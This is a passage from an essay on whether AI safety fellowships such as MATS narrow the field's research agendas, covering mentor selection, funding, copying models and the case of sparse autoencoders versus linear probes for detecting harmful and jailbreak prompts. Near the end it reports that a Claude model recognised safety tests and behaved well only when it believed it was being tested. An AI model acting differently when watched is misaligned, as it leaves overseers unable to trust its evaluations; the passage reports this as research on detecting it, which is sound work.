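Kitcher reached a similar conclusion about choosing between two rival theories, one of which must be true. In his model, dividing the workforce is better when p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁. The probabilities of the two theories are q₁ and q₂, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. If everyone backs one theory, the community gains u₁ if the theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community tests both and settles the question later, it gains a smaller value, u₂. If the probabilities are 55 and 45 percent and p is one half, dividing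 is better as long as u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. Urgency favours concentration because it lowers u₂. People who expect very powerful AI within three years can therefore reasonably want a narrower field than people who expect it in twenty.

**AI safety researchers disagree about the odds.** Suppose half the field thinks A has the 50 percent ceiling and the other half thinks B does. An even split gives a 55.8 percent chance of success whoever is right. Putting everyone on A gives 49.7 percent if A's supporters are right and 19.9 percent if they are wrong. Disagreement about which agenda is best is a reason to divide the field more evenly.

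Another kind of disagreement has the opposite effect. Someone might agree that A is best but think that B's ceiling is 2 percent. The best split would then be 89 to 11, adding only about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success. Sceptics of unusual agendas can therefore accept the theory and still see little harm in neglecting those agendas. So most of the argument about narrowing is about how promising the neglected agendas are, which models of the division of labour can't settle.

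### What happens when a star scientist dies

The models also leave out the possibility that leading researchers discourage competing ideas. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied this in the life sciences. Among nearly 13,000 eminent scientists in the United States, they identified 452 who died while still active in research between 1975 and 2003. They mapped the small subfields where each had worked, using a program that finds related articles, and compared them with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The timing of an early death usually has little to do with the state of a subfield, so later differences between the two groups probably result from the scientist's death.

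After a star died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more on average. These outsiders' additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The researchers concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field. They also found that outsiders were less likely to enter close-knit subfields.

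This study is better evidence than a simulation would be that prominent people can narrow a field without intending to. But the effect could be stronger or weaker in AI safety than in the life sciences. Leading AI safety researchers recruit outsiders through fellowships, which should make the field easier to enter. They also choose the fellows and propose many of the projects, so newcomers may be less likely to bring different ideas. The study also measured success by citations, which are a poor guide to whether research will prevent a catastrophe.

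### When a lopsided portfolio is a fault

A lopsided portfolio is a fault if the next researcher would do more good on a neglected agenda than on a popular one. This is most likely when:

- the popular agenda already has so many people that more of them add little;
- the neglected agenda could still work if the popular one failed, or the popular one needs its results;
- enough people could join the neglected agenda for it to make real progress;
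- they would have time to finish the work before it was needed.

The mistake is worse if it is hard to correct. If a few people already work on an agenda, the field can expand it when the evidence changes because they can supervise others, but without them it has to retrain experienced researchers or start again from the published papers. A planner who was unsure about an agenda's prospects would therefore have a reason to keep a small group working on it, even if the group achieved little in the meantime.

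These conditions apply to the whole field, so even a program with what MATS calls a "diverse portfolio of research bets" can contribute to the problem if every other program leaves out the same agendas it does.

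## Who decides which topics newcomers work on

A neglected agenda can survive only if some newcomers find their way to it. Critics of the fellowships think that established researchers control the route and mostly reproduce themselves. This mentor-supply argument has four premises:

1. Newcomers work on what mentors offer.
2. Mentors offer their own agendas.
3. Fellows stay with the agenda they learned.
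4. Former fellows become the next mentors.

Together these would form a loop that keeps large agendas large and small ones small, however promising they are.

### How well the premises hold

Newcomers to MATS mostly work on topics that mentors offer, because they apply to particular streams. According to the program's *Summer 2025* page, fellows and mentors develop research directions together, and fellows become more independent as the program goes on. Mentors' influence should therefore be strongest at the start, when fellows know least about the alternatives.

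Applicants have some choice among the streams. *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned 2026 analysis that appears to draw on MATS's application records, covers the 108 people who accepted a place in the summer 2026 cohort. Forty of them (37 percent) joined the stream they had ranked first, and 66 (61 percent) joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked lower, and 18 joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Most people therefore got something close to what they wanted among the streams on offer, but they couldn't rank a topic that no stream covered.

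A formula scored the applications for empirical research before mentors saw them. It gave research skills half the weight, technical execution 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. It counted research skills in full if an applicant's experience directly matched their chosen streams, at 85 percent if the experience was in an adjacent area, and at 60 percent if it was in a distant one. An applicant who scored 8 out of 10 on everything would keep an 8 with directly relevant experience but drop to 6.4 with experience in a distant field. About 600 people with the highest totals went on to the next stage.

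This discount favours people who have already started working on an agenda over people who might bring something to it from elsewhere. That may be sensible if relevant experience makes better fellows, but according to the summary of the same analyses, application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows.

Mentors have good reason to offer their own agendas. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked mentors what they would have given up to take on one more fellow, and 95 percent said the time would have come out of their own projects. Mentors who give up that time will usually want the fellow's work to help those projects, and mentors often named progress on their own projects as a benefit of mentoring.

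Students can also influence what their supervisors work on. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, cites a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models. They wrote that students' demand for advisers had pushed some academics in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, to embrace mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

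It is harder to tell whether fellows stay with the agenda they learned, but the program pushes them strongly to do so. MATS says that about 75 percent of fellows continue into the extension, which accounts for roughly 60 percent of fellows' total time at MATS. It decides who may continue based partly on the mentor's endorsement and partly on a double-blind review of the fellow's work. A fellow who wants the extension therefore has a reason to keep working on something the mentor values.

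The evidence on what happens after that is mostly anecdotal. In 2024, MATS published survey answers from 72 alumni, 46 percent of those from its first four programs, but didn't count how many were still working on the agenda of their stream. One was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project, and another had continued their MATS research at Oxford. But a third was a postdoctoral researcher on topics outside alignment, and a fourth was considering a move from technical work to governance. Contacts made through the program might also keep alumni on the same agenda. Sixty-three percent had met a research collaborator through it, and 54 percent a mentor or adviser.

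Some former fellows do become mentors. The best-known example is Marius Hobbhahn, who went through MATS and then co-founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. MATS describes him as an alumnus and mentor, and he has advised it on which mentors to accept. But this can't be the usual career, because MATS counted 446 fellows over the previous four years in its call for the summer 2026 program, and that program had 100 mentors. Even if all 100 had been former fellows, more than three quarters of former fellows would not have been mentoring there. MATS doesn't seem to have published the share of its mentors who are alumni. In the winter of 2023-24, 16 of its 23 mentors were new to mentoring at MATS, according to Rocket and colleagues, though some of these may have been former fellows.

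### The chain of trust

In what MATS calls a "chain of trust", its staff choose advisers, the advisers rate researchers who want to be mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose a project. Staff can overrule or adjust the decisions at each stage. MATS set up this system because its staff are not experts in every kind of AI safety research, and it published the details to show funders and collaborators that its choices were reasonable.

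MATS executives used to review potential mentors themselves and consult experts they trusted. Rocket and colleagues announced the change to an advisory board after a winter cohort dominated by interpretability. For the Winter 2024-25 program, staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30 of them, of whom 12 were available. The 12 worked at safety nonprofits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of companies that build leading models. Most listed more than one field, so the numbers in this table add up to more than 12.

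| Field | Advisers | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Control and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 6 | |
| Interpretability | 6 | 5 in mechanistic interpretability, 5 in concept-based interpretability |
| Evaluations and demonstrations of misaligned behaviour | 5 | 3 of them also tested for dangerous capabilities |
| Governance, national security and information security | 5 | 4 in governance, 4 in national security, 3 in information security |
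| Scalable oversight | 3 | |
| Cooperative AI, value alignment and agent foundations | 3 | 2 in cooperative AI, 2 in value alignment, 1 in agent foundations |

Each adviser rated applicants from 1 to 10 overall and suggested how many fellows each applicant should have. Advisers also stated how confident they were and whether they had a conflict of interest. They focused on applicants in their own areas. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one had at least three. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more and some who averaged between 5 and 7, partly for variety. It also accepted one person who came forward after it had expected to settle the numbers, because that person was very prominent in the field.

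The make-up of the panel could matter most for small agendas. The panel had only one adviser in agent foundations, so anyone in that area who had three reviews got at least two from people who worked on something else. An interpretability researcher could get four reviews from specialists. If the agent foundations specialist gave a researcher a 9 and three other advisers each gave a 5, the average would be 6, which is too low for automatic acceptance, and the staff would have to decide. But MATS also took advisers' confidence into account, and it paid special attention to specialists' ratings in some neglected areas.

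At first, MATS did not say who the advisers were. One reader of its account objected that outsiders learned very little from categories such as "interested in AI control", and that names would show who was accountable. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisers without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, where reviewers can be frank without fear of reprisal, and said the integrity of such a process depends on the editors, in this case MATS and its main funders. The reader answered that anonymous review was a recent practice with a poor record. The reader also suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, does with the people who recommend its grants.

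MATS later named ten of the twelve, and the other two asked not to be named. The list includes interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, and Hobbhahn. Some advisers are also mentors. Nanda and Lee Sharkey, another adviser, both supervised fellows in the winter of 2023-24. MATS ignored any ratings advisers gave their own applications. For the summer of 2025, it added five advisers, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who work on cooperation between AI systems and had also been mentors.

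Outsiders can judge from the names how broad the panel was, but they can't tell whether advisers gave higher marks to work that resembled their own, because the ratings are still private. A conflict-of-interest rule can't remove this kind of bias, since an adviser may honestly believe that the best research is the kind they chose to do.

### More would-be mentors than places

The mentor-supply argument fits a program that takes any senior researcher it can get. MATS was once in that position and accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in the summer of 2022. By the winter of 2026, it accepted 27 percent, according to a comment under *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who run MATS. The essay reports that mentor applications have grown by a factor of 2.2 a year, compared with 1.8 for fellows.

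This gave MATS a lot of choice. For the Winter 2024-25 program, 87 researchers applied to mentor and wanted 223 fellows between them, but MATS expected to have 80 places. It accepted 38 mentors and ended up with 77 fellows, after some mentors took fewer people than MATS had offered them. For the summer of 2025, 115 researchers applied to mentor, and MATS accepted about half.

MATS could therefore have assembled a very different cohort from the same applications. The researchers asked for about 2.6 fellows each on average. At that rate, the 24 who worked on interpretability could have filled about 60 of the 80 places. The 15 in the agency track, which includes agent foundations, could have filled nearly 40, but that track had ten fellows. Judging by numbers alone, agent foundations and related topics were limited by how many places MATS gave them rather than by a lack of willing supervisors.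 Some of the 15 may have had poor ratings, but MATS hasn't published ratings by track.

If a program has three times as many requests from mentors as places, its staff and advisers make the decisive choices and are responsible for any narrowing that results. An agenda can still be missing because no senior researcher works on it or wants to supervise it, but a program that has to turn most mentors away can't generally blame a shortage of mentors.

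In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. There can still be a surplus of would-be mentors, because a fellow stays for a few months while MATS pays the stipend and provides a research manager, whereas an employee needs a salary and supervision for years. The shortage that limits newcomers' choices may therefore come after the fellowship, when they look for a job on the agenda they have learned.

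Money also limited the number of places. Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter of 2023-24, MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so its executives decided how many each mentor got. They might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a less experienced mentor a first. This is a reasonable way to use scarce money, but it favors agendas that already have experienced mentors.

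### What copying alone can do

Even if the loop worked perfectly, so that every new mentor worked on the agenda of the person who trained them, the popular agendas would not necessarily take over. A probability model called the Pólya urn shows why. An urn starts with a few balls of two colours, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. Here the balls are mentors and the colours are agendas A and B, so each new mentor takes up the agenda of a randomly chosen existing mentor.

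If new mentors join agendas in proportion to their size and agenda A has 60 percent of the mentors, the next mentor joins A with a probability of 60 percent. A's expected share therefore stays at 60 percent at every step, even though A, as the larger agenda, gains more new people on average.

A single field can end up far from the average, especially if it starts small. If each agenda starts with one mentor, the first newcomer makes the split 2 to 1. The agenda that is ahead then has a two-thirds chance of getting the next newcomer. After two newcomers, splits of 3 to 1, 2 to 2 and 1 to 3 are equally likely. This pattern continues, so every final split is equally likely. A field that begins this way has a 20 percent chance of ending with more than 90 percent of its mentors in one agenda, even though neither agenda was better.

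If agenda A starts with a mentors and the other agenda with b, the variance of A's final share is ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)). With ten mentors each, the variance is 100 / (400 × 21), or about 0.012, so the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points.

| Mentors at the start | Average final share of A | Standard deviation | Chance that one agenda ends above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 points | 60% |
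| 3 and 3 | 50% | 19 points | 33% |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 11 points | 7% |

So copying preserves chance differences among the first few mentors, who matter much more than later ones. It also makes a field slightly more concentrated on average, because a random move in either direction away from an even split counts as concentration. Starting from the 38 mentors that MATS accepted for Winter 2024-25, copying alone would eventually raise the average chance that two randomly chosen mentors share a track from 21 to 23 percent. The effective number of tracks would fall from 4.7 to about 4.3, however many mentors MATS added. Critics who expect a drastic narrowing need to identify some other cause as well.

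One possibility is that mentors on some agendas train more future mentors than those on others. If agendas A and B each start with ten mentors, and each mentor on A produces new mentors at one and a half times the rate of a mentor on B, then A will have about 71 percent of the mentors by the time there are 200 in total, and its share will keep rising. Something similar could happen at MATS, where interpretability mentors in Winter 2024-25 took on twice as many fellows each as governance mentors, but only if the extra fellows go on to mentor.

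Newcomers might also prefer large agendas out of proportion to their size, for example because large agendas offer more jobs and more people to talk to. If the number of newcomers an agenda attracted were proportional to the square of its share of mentors, one with 60 percent of the mentors would attract 69 percent of newcomers. Its lead would grow until it had nearly everyone.

Mentors also leave, but in the urn model they never do, so no agenda can die out. If the field instead stayed at 20 mentors, and each one who left were replaced by someone with the agenda of a randomly chosen mentor, an agenda with a single mentor would eventually vanish in 95 percent of cases. This drift is slow for larger groups, and MATS began only in 2021. With two agendas of ten mentors each, the chance that two randomly chosen mentors work on different agendas would take about seven complete turnovers of the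 field to halve.

Mentors who are not alumni of the programs pull the field's mix of agendas towards the mix that outsiders bring. If half of all new mentors are outsiders, a tenfold increase in the number of mentors removes about two thirds of the gap between the two mixes. If only a tenth are outsiders, it removes about a fifth. The share of alumni among new mentors would therefore be one of the most useful figures a program could publish.

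### Whether programs cause the mix or mirror it

Rocket and colleagues at MATS wrote that the program might unintentionally change the composition of AI safety if it supported too many mentors with one style of research, because it had about 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers. When they assessed mentors, they considered how each choice would shape ideas and talent elsewhere, and whether the mentor already had a good supply of recruits from a university or an employer.

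A single cohort can't change the field's mix of topics much. Suppose 100 of the 500 researchers work on interpretability, and half of a cohort of 60 joins them. Interpretability's share rises from 20 to 23 percent. After ten such cohorts, it would be 36 percent, if every fellow stayed and nobody else entered the field. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so ten would take little more than three years. Other programs add far more people. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research fellowships in 2026 alone. That is about twice the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count of the field, though many fellows will attend more than one program or leave.

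Whether this growth narrows the field depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. When MATS asked its fellows in the winter of 2023-24, 24 percent said they would most likely have been doing alignment research on their own, and 13 percent with a mentor. Another 21 percent would have been working outside alignment at a technology company, and 13 percent would have been taking classes. MATS could therefore have drawn only about 37 percent of that group, or 23 people, away from other safety research. Even if it had changed the topics of all 23, it would have moved less than 5 percent of the field.

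The survey asked what kind of work people would have done, not which agenda they would have chosen. One fellow thought they would otherwise have done similar research with less guidance, which suggests the program didn't change their topic. Some of the alumni who replied in 2024 described a bigger effect. One said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and weren't sure whether the change was for the better.

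Mentors' answers support the view that programs mirror the field. Of those who replied, 74 percent said mentoring took time away from the same projects they pursued outside MATS, and only 26 percent would have spent some of that time on projects they otherwise couldn't get to. Without the program, most would probably have had the same agenda with fewer people working on it. This means MATS amplified an existing mix of research more than it created a new one. Some mentors also said they would have supervised people in a different program, so closing MATS wouldn't have removed all of its influence.

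All of these answers are participants' guesses about what they would have done without the program. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Every program that discussed what would have happened without it relied on participants' own accounts. MATS reported that 78 percent of alumni with publications said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines a weak claim with a fairly strong one.

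Thomas-Walters thought the most significant number in MATS's survey might be the 30 percent of alumni who would have come without a stipend. People that motivated would probably have gone into alignment research anyway, so MATS may be taking credit for people it merely selected. If so, it has enlarged the field by less than its placement figures suggest. But the charge of narrowing becomes more plausible, because they would have worked on some agenda without the program, and MATS may have replaced it with their mentor's.

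A MATS representative replied to the audit that the program mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety careers quickly. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, which studies how a network's internal structure develops during training, said in a testimonial that something like this agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. He has reason to be generous to a program that helped him, but if he is right, MATS brought forward a new line of research as well as supplying people to established ones.

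### Employers and funders

Employers can influence newcomers' topics most clearly by mentoring them. For summer 2026, MATS offered fellows places with whole research groups, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team. A group that sets a fellow's project may later be hiring, so it has little reason to offer topics it would not hire for.

Employers also influence what a program looks for. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic argued that the organisations with the most money just want machine learning researchers, so MATS attracts people who want those jobs and measures its success by how well it supplies those organisations. The essay's author agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about the ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, but unlike the critic, considered this a good thing.

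Placement figures can't show how much of this influence the programs add. In the 2024 survey, 49 percent of alumni were employed or interning in alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The second condition also matters for the mix of topics. Suppose a company plans to hire ten people for interpretability and five for control. If it can fill all the posts without a fellowship, the program affects who gets them, but the company's budget determines how many people work on each topic. The program has more influence where posts would otherwise stay empty, or where a former fellow starts an organisation.

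Independent researchers depend on funders, and so do the programs. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave MATS $3.38 million for its 6.0 and 7.0 cohorts, the latter in Winter 2024-25. MATS's other donors in 2024 included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Foresight Institute. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS picks mentors before fellows partly because the number of fellows it can afford depends to some extent on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. Such a program can choose a mentor who is unpopular with funders, but its cohort may be smaller as a result. Grantmakers also sat on the panel that rated mentors.

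Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them, according to Transformer. The article gives no grant figures to test this claim, and Hendrycks has his own views about which research deserves funding. Transformer also argues more broadly that a small circle of donors supports much of the training in the field. Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible. Transformer has no obvious motive to exaggerate, since Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

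Funders can influence topics more directly with calls for proposals, which invite applications for specified kinds of work. *AI safety undervalues founders* complains that Open Philanthropy's publicity concentrates on individual researchers, even though its calls also cover new organisations. The essay asks for calls devoted to new organisations, with examples of what the funder would like to see. This assumes that people will start the kinds of organisations a funder asks for. If they do, a list of research topics in a call could steer people in the same way. Fellows are likely to be receptive to such a list, because over the winter of 2023-24 they came to see funding as a bigger obstacle to a career in alignment than they had at the start.

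None of these groups controls the whole path, and the relatively large agency track at MATS doesn't just reflect the job market. But if several programs depend on the same donors and send their graduates to the same employers, they are likely to favor similar topics, and a newcomer whose interests don't fit one program may not fit the others either.

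## Two fashionable agendas: sparse autoencoders and evaluations

In the winter of 2023-24, about half the research MATS fellows presented was on interpretability. Interpretability researchers were excited at the time about a new technique, the sparse autoencoder. MATS decided that it had too much interpretability and planned to make room for other agendas, including evaluations. In 2025, researchers compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods and mostly got disappointing results.

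### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each stage of its computation, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, known as an activation. Researchers want to identify concepts from this list, but a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers, so it represents each concept as a pattern across the whole list.

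A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to find those patterns. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f, and its decoder uses f to rebuild the activation as x̂:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = V f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, V, b and c are numbers that the network learns. Each entry of f is a latent. The widest autoencoders in common use have about a million latents, but only a few dozen or a few hundred are active for any one word. During training, the network adjusts its numbers to make the following sum as small as possible:

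Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how much the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The rest of the loss is a sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every active latent. Suppose the network can rebuild an activation with 20 latents and an error of 1.0, or with 60 latents and an error of 0.4. If λ is 0.05, the losses are 2.0 and 3.4, so the network learns to use 20. If λ is 0.01, they are 1.2 and 1.0, so it learns to use 60. Some versions penalise the total size of the latents instead of their number, and others keep only the largest few.

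The penalty should push each latent to stand for something that recurs in text, such as a place name or a legal phrase. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the passages that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe them. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder may turn up some they hadn't thought of.

But a low loss doesn't prove that the latents match the concepts the model uses, and nobody has a list of the true concepts to check them against. A Google DeepMind team that includes Neel Nanda (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) gave this as a reason to judge the method by whether it helps with practical tasks.

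### Why it suited newcomers

Training a good set of autoencoders on a large model is expensive, but newcomers could use sets that others had published. Google DeepMind had released a large set, Gemma Scope, for its open Gemma models, and another group had released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama models. Anyone could type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia and see which latents it activated. MATS fellows organised their own event around the site during the winter 2023-24 program.

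Researchers could also use the loss as a ready-made score, checking whether a new autoencoder design rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reviews earlier papers on lower reconstruction error, faster training, new weaknesses and fixes for them, and benchmarks. Many of these topics are small enough for a fellowship.

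Smith and colleagues' work on one weakness of sparse autoencoders is a good example. Some latents are active on a large share of words and seem to have no clear meaning. The usual penalty doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the average number of active latents, so one latent active on 10 percent of words adds as much to the penalty as ten latents each active on 1 percent. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which removed most of the overactive latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. A project like this has a clear problem, a small change to a formula and a measurable result, which is about as much as most people could hope to finish in ten weeks.

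In the winter of 2023-24, Nanda also accepted 30 people into a remote course of about a month. Applicants had to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. The course included lectures on sparse autoencoders, live research sessions and a reading group on *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that had done much to popularise the method. Participants then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and ten of them went on to the main program. Another 14 people audited the course, knowing that they couldn't progress.

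In a progress update from that period, Google DeepMind described the two main goals of Nanda's team as applying sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. So his fellows were learning what one of the leading groups considered most important at the time. But the course's discussion topics also included whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all.

### Half of a cohort

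Rocket and colleagues reported that 52 percent of the winter cohort's final presentations featured interpretability, and that these talks filled the first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability, of which sparse autoencoders were only a part, featured in 37 percent of talks.

Counting people instead of talks gives a lower figure. In the comments under the retrospective, MATS said that 44 percent of fellows, about 28 of 63, were working on interpretability. That is still more than twice interpretability's share of technical staff in the 2025 count of the field. Ten of the 28 were Nanda's fellows.

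MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been "relatively over-represented" and decided to reduce its share in favour of evaluations, scalable oversight and control. By the winter of 2024-25, interpretability's share of fellows had fallen to 23 percent. MATS made this decision in 2024, before the most damaging results on sparse autoencoders appeared. It described the problem as one of balance, which it could judge without knowing whether the method would work.

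Outside MATS, some critics thought the enthusiasm had little to do with scientific merit. Dan Hendrycks had blamed Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers, while Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe pointed to more ordinary incentives. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," they wrote, in a passage quoted in Transformer. According to the same article, natural language processing researchers complained that the new trainees didn't engage seriously with mainstream academic venues and so tended to reinvent existing methods.

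The DeepMind team gave a scientific reason for its work on sparse autoencoders. It had hoped they would provide a readable version of any activation, which would have made most other interpretability work much easier. A benefit that large can justify a lot of work even when success is unlikely. The incentives Saphra and Wiegreffe describe could still explain why so many people took up the method, and why few of them checked whether it beat older ones.

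### The comparisons with simpler methods

Smith and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting when a user asks a model for help with something harmful, a task with obvious practical value. A linear probe is a much older technique that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights learned from labelled examples.

The team trained both on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals, and some of the harmless ones looked dangerous. The important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well here, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

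The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Detectors that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Detectors that used about 20 latents fitted the training data but did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

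The team also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. This made very little difference on familiar prompts, but it lowered the AUROC on unfamiliar ones by 0.048, so the probe put about one pair of prompts in twenty in the wrong order instead of about one in a thousand. The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information the task needed.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks.

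Kantamneni and colleagues, who include Nanda and another member of the DeepMind team, ran a much broader test. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or a named athlete played basketball. For each task, they picked whichever of several standard methods did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with sparse autoencoder probes among the options. If sparse autoencoders were a useful addition to a researcher's tools, the average result should have improved.

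The selection process picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer rare, or mislabeling up to half of the examples. Sparse autoencoders did not improve the average result in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, ordinary logistic regression did better than the sparse autoencoder probes.

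Kantamneni and colleagues published the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading peer-reviewed conference. It is stronger evidence than the harmful-prompt test because it covers many more tasks. But both studies were mainly about classification, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that sparse autoencoders could help with other work.

### Disagreement about what the tests showed

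Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used sparse autoencoders himself, thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong conclusion. In his view, even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. The experiments tested whether a classifier works better on new data when it relies on only a few sensible concepts. If it doesn't, that is a limit of interpretability in general rather than a flaw in sparse autoencoders.

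Marks thought interpretability was most promising when researchers can't collect data that isolates the behaviour they want to remove. For example, suppose a model has to guess professions from short biographies, and in the training data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. The model may learn to guess gender instead, and no training example shows the difference. Marks and his colleagues had removed this shortcut by switching off the latents that people identified as related to gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks conceded that the task was easier than he had thought, but not that the approach was wrong.

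A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing experiments were only one reason the team changed its mind. Other efforts had failed, including attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The autoencoders also missed some concepts and split others strangely, and their few clear successes seemed contrived. The team member thought good uses would be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

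Marks's objection weakens the claim that the experiments showed sparse autoencoders to be bad at finding a model's concepts. It is a weaker argument for training many more people in the method, since a program has to consider whether its fellows' work will be useful. If simple methods do as well on most practical tasks, further refinements to sparse autoencoders will probably achieve little. Marks also agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their mind a good deal.

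### DeepMind's change of direction

After these results, the Google DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. At the end of 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change. The team would no longer aim for a nearly complete explanation of how a neural network works. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

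The team admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its earlier work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by reconstruction and sparsity. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether the method could do what the team hoped. It now recommends trying the simplest approach first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and aims to know within two weeks whether a new direction is promising.

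*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for tying research to clear safety goals, and its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it thought it was in one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The most effective pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

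Even *A Pragmatic Vision* calls the attempt to explain networks fully one reasonable bet among several. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the change because researchers who study a model's internals have extra work that those who only prompt the model do not. If both compete on the same tasks, the interpretability work that survives will be whatever scored well, even if it didn't help anyone understand the model. This is a fair worry about projects whose benefits are far off, but the reply doesn't explain how researchers should find out that such a project has failed, which was the main difficulty with sparse autoencoders.

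Later evidence on the method has also been discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features in advance, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. An artificial test may not resemble a real language model, but real models have no list of true concepts to check against.

Researchers have not abandoned the method. DeepMind still considers it powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and says it is excited about research that uses it to expose a scheming model. In a MATS project supervised by the DeepMind team, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts when they came across latents that signal whether the model knows anything about a person or thing. By changing these latents, they could make a model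 invent an answer where it would have admitted ignorance, or decline a simple question. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to Kantamneni and colleagues' study, says it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of the method, as long as people don't mistake this for a belief that the current version works well.

Some MATS streams also pursue the broader aim. In the autumn 2026 program, the Alignment Research Center's stream does so with mathematics, and the Anthropic stream still lists model internals among its topics.

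### What the crowd cost

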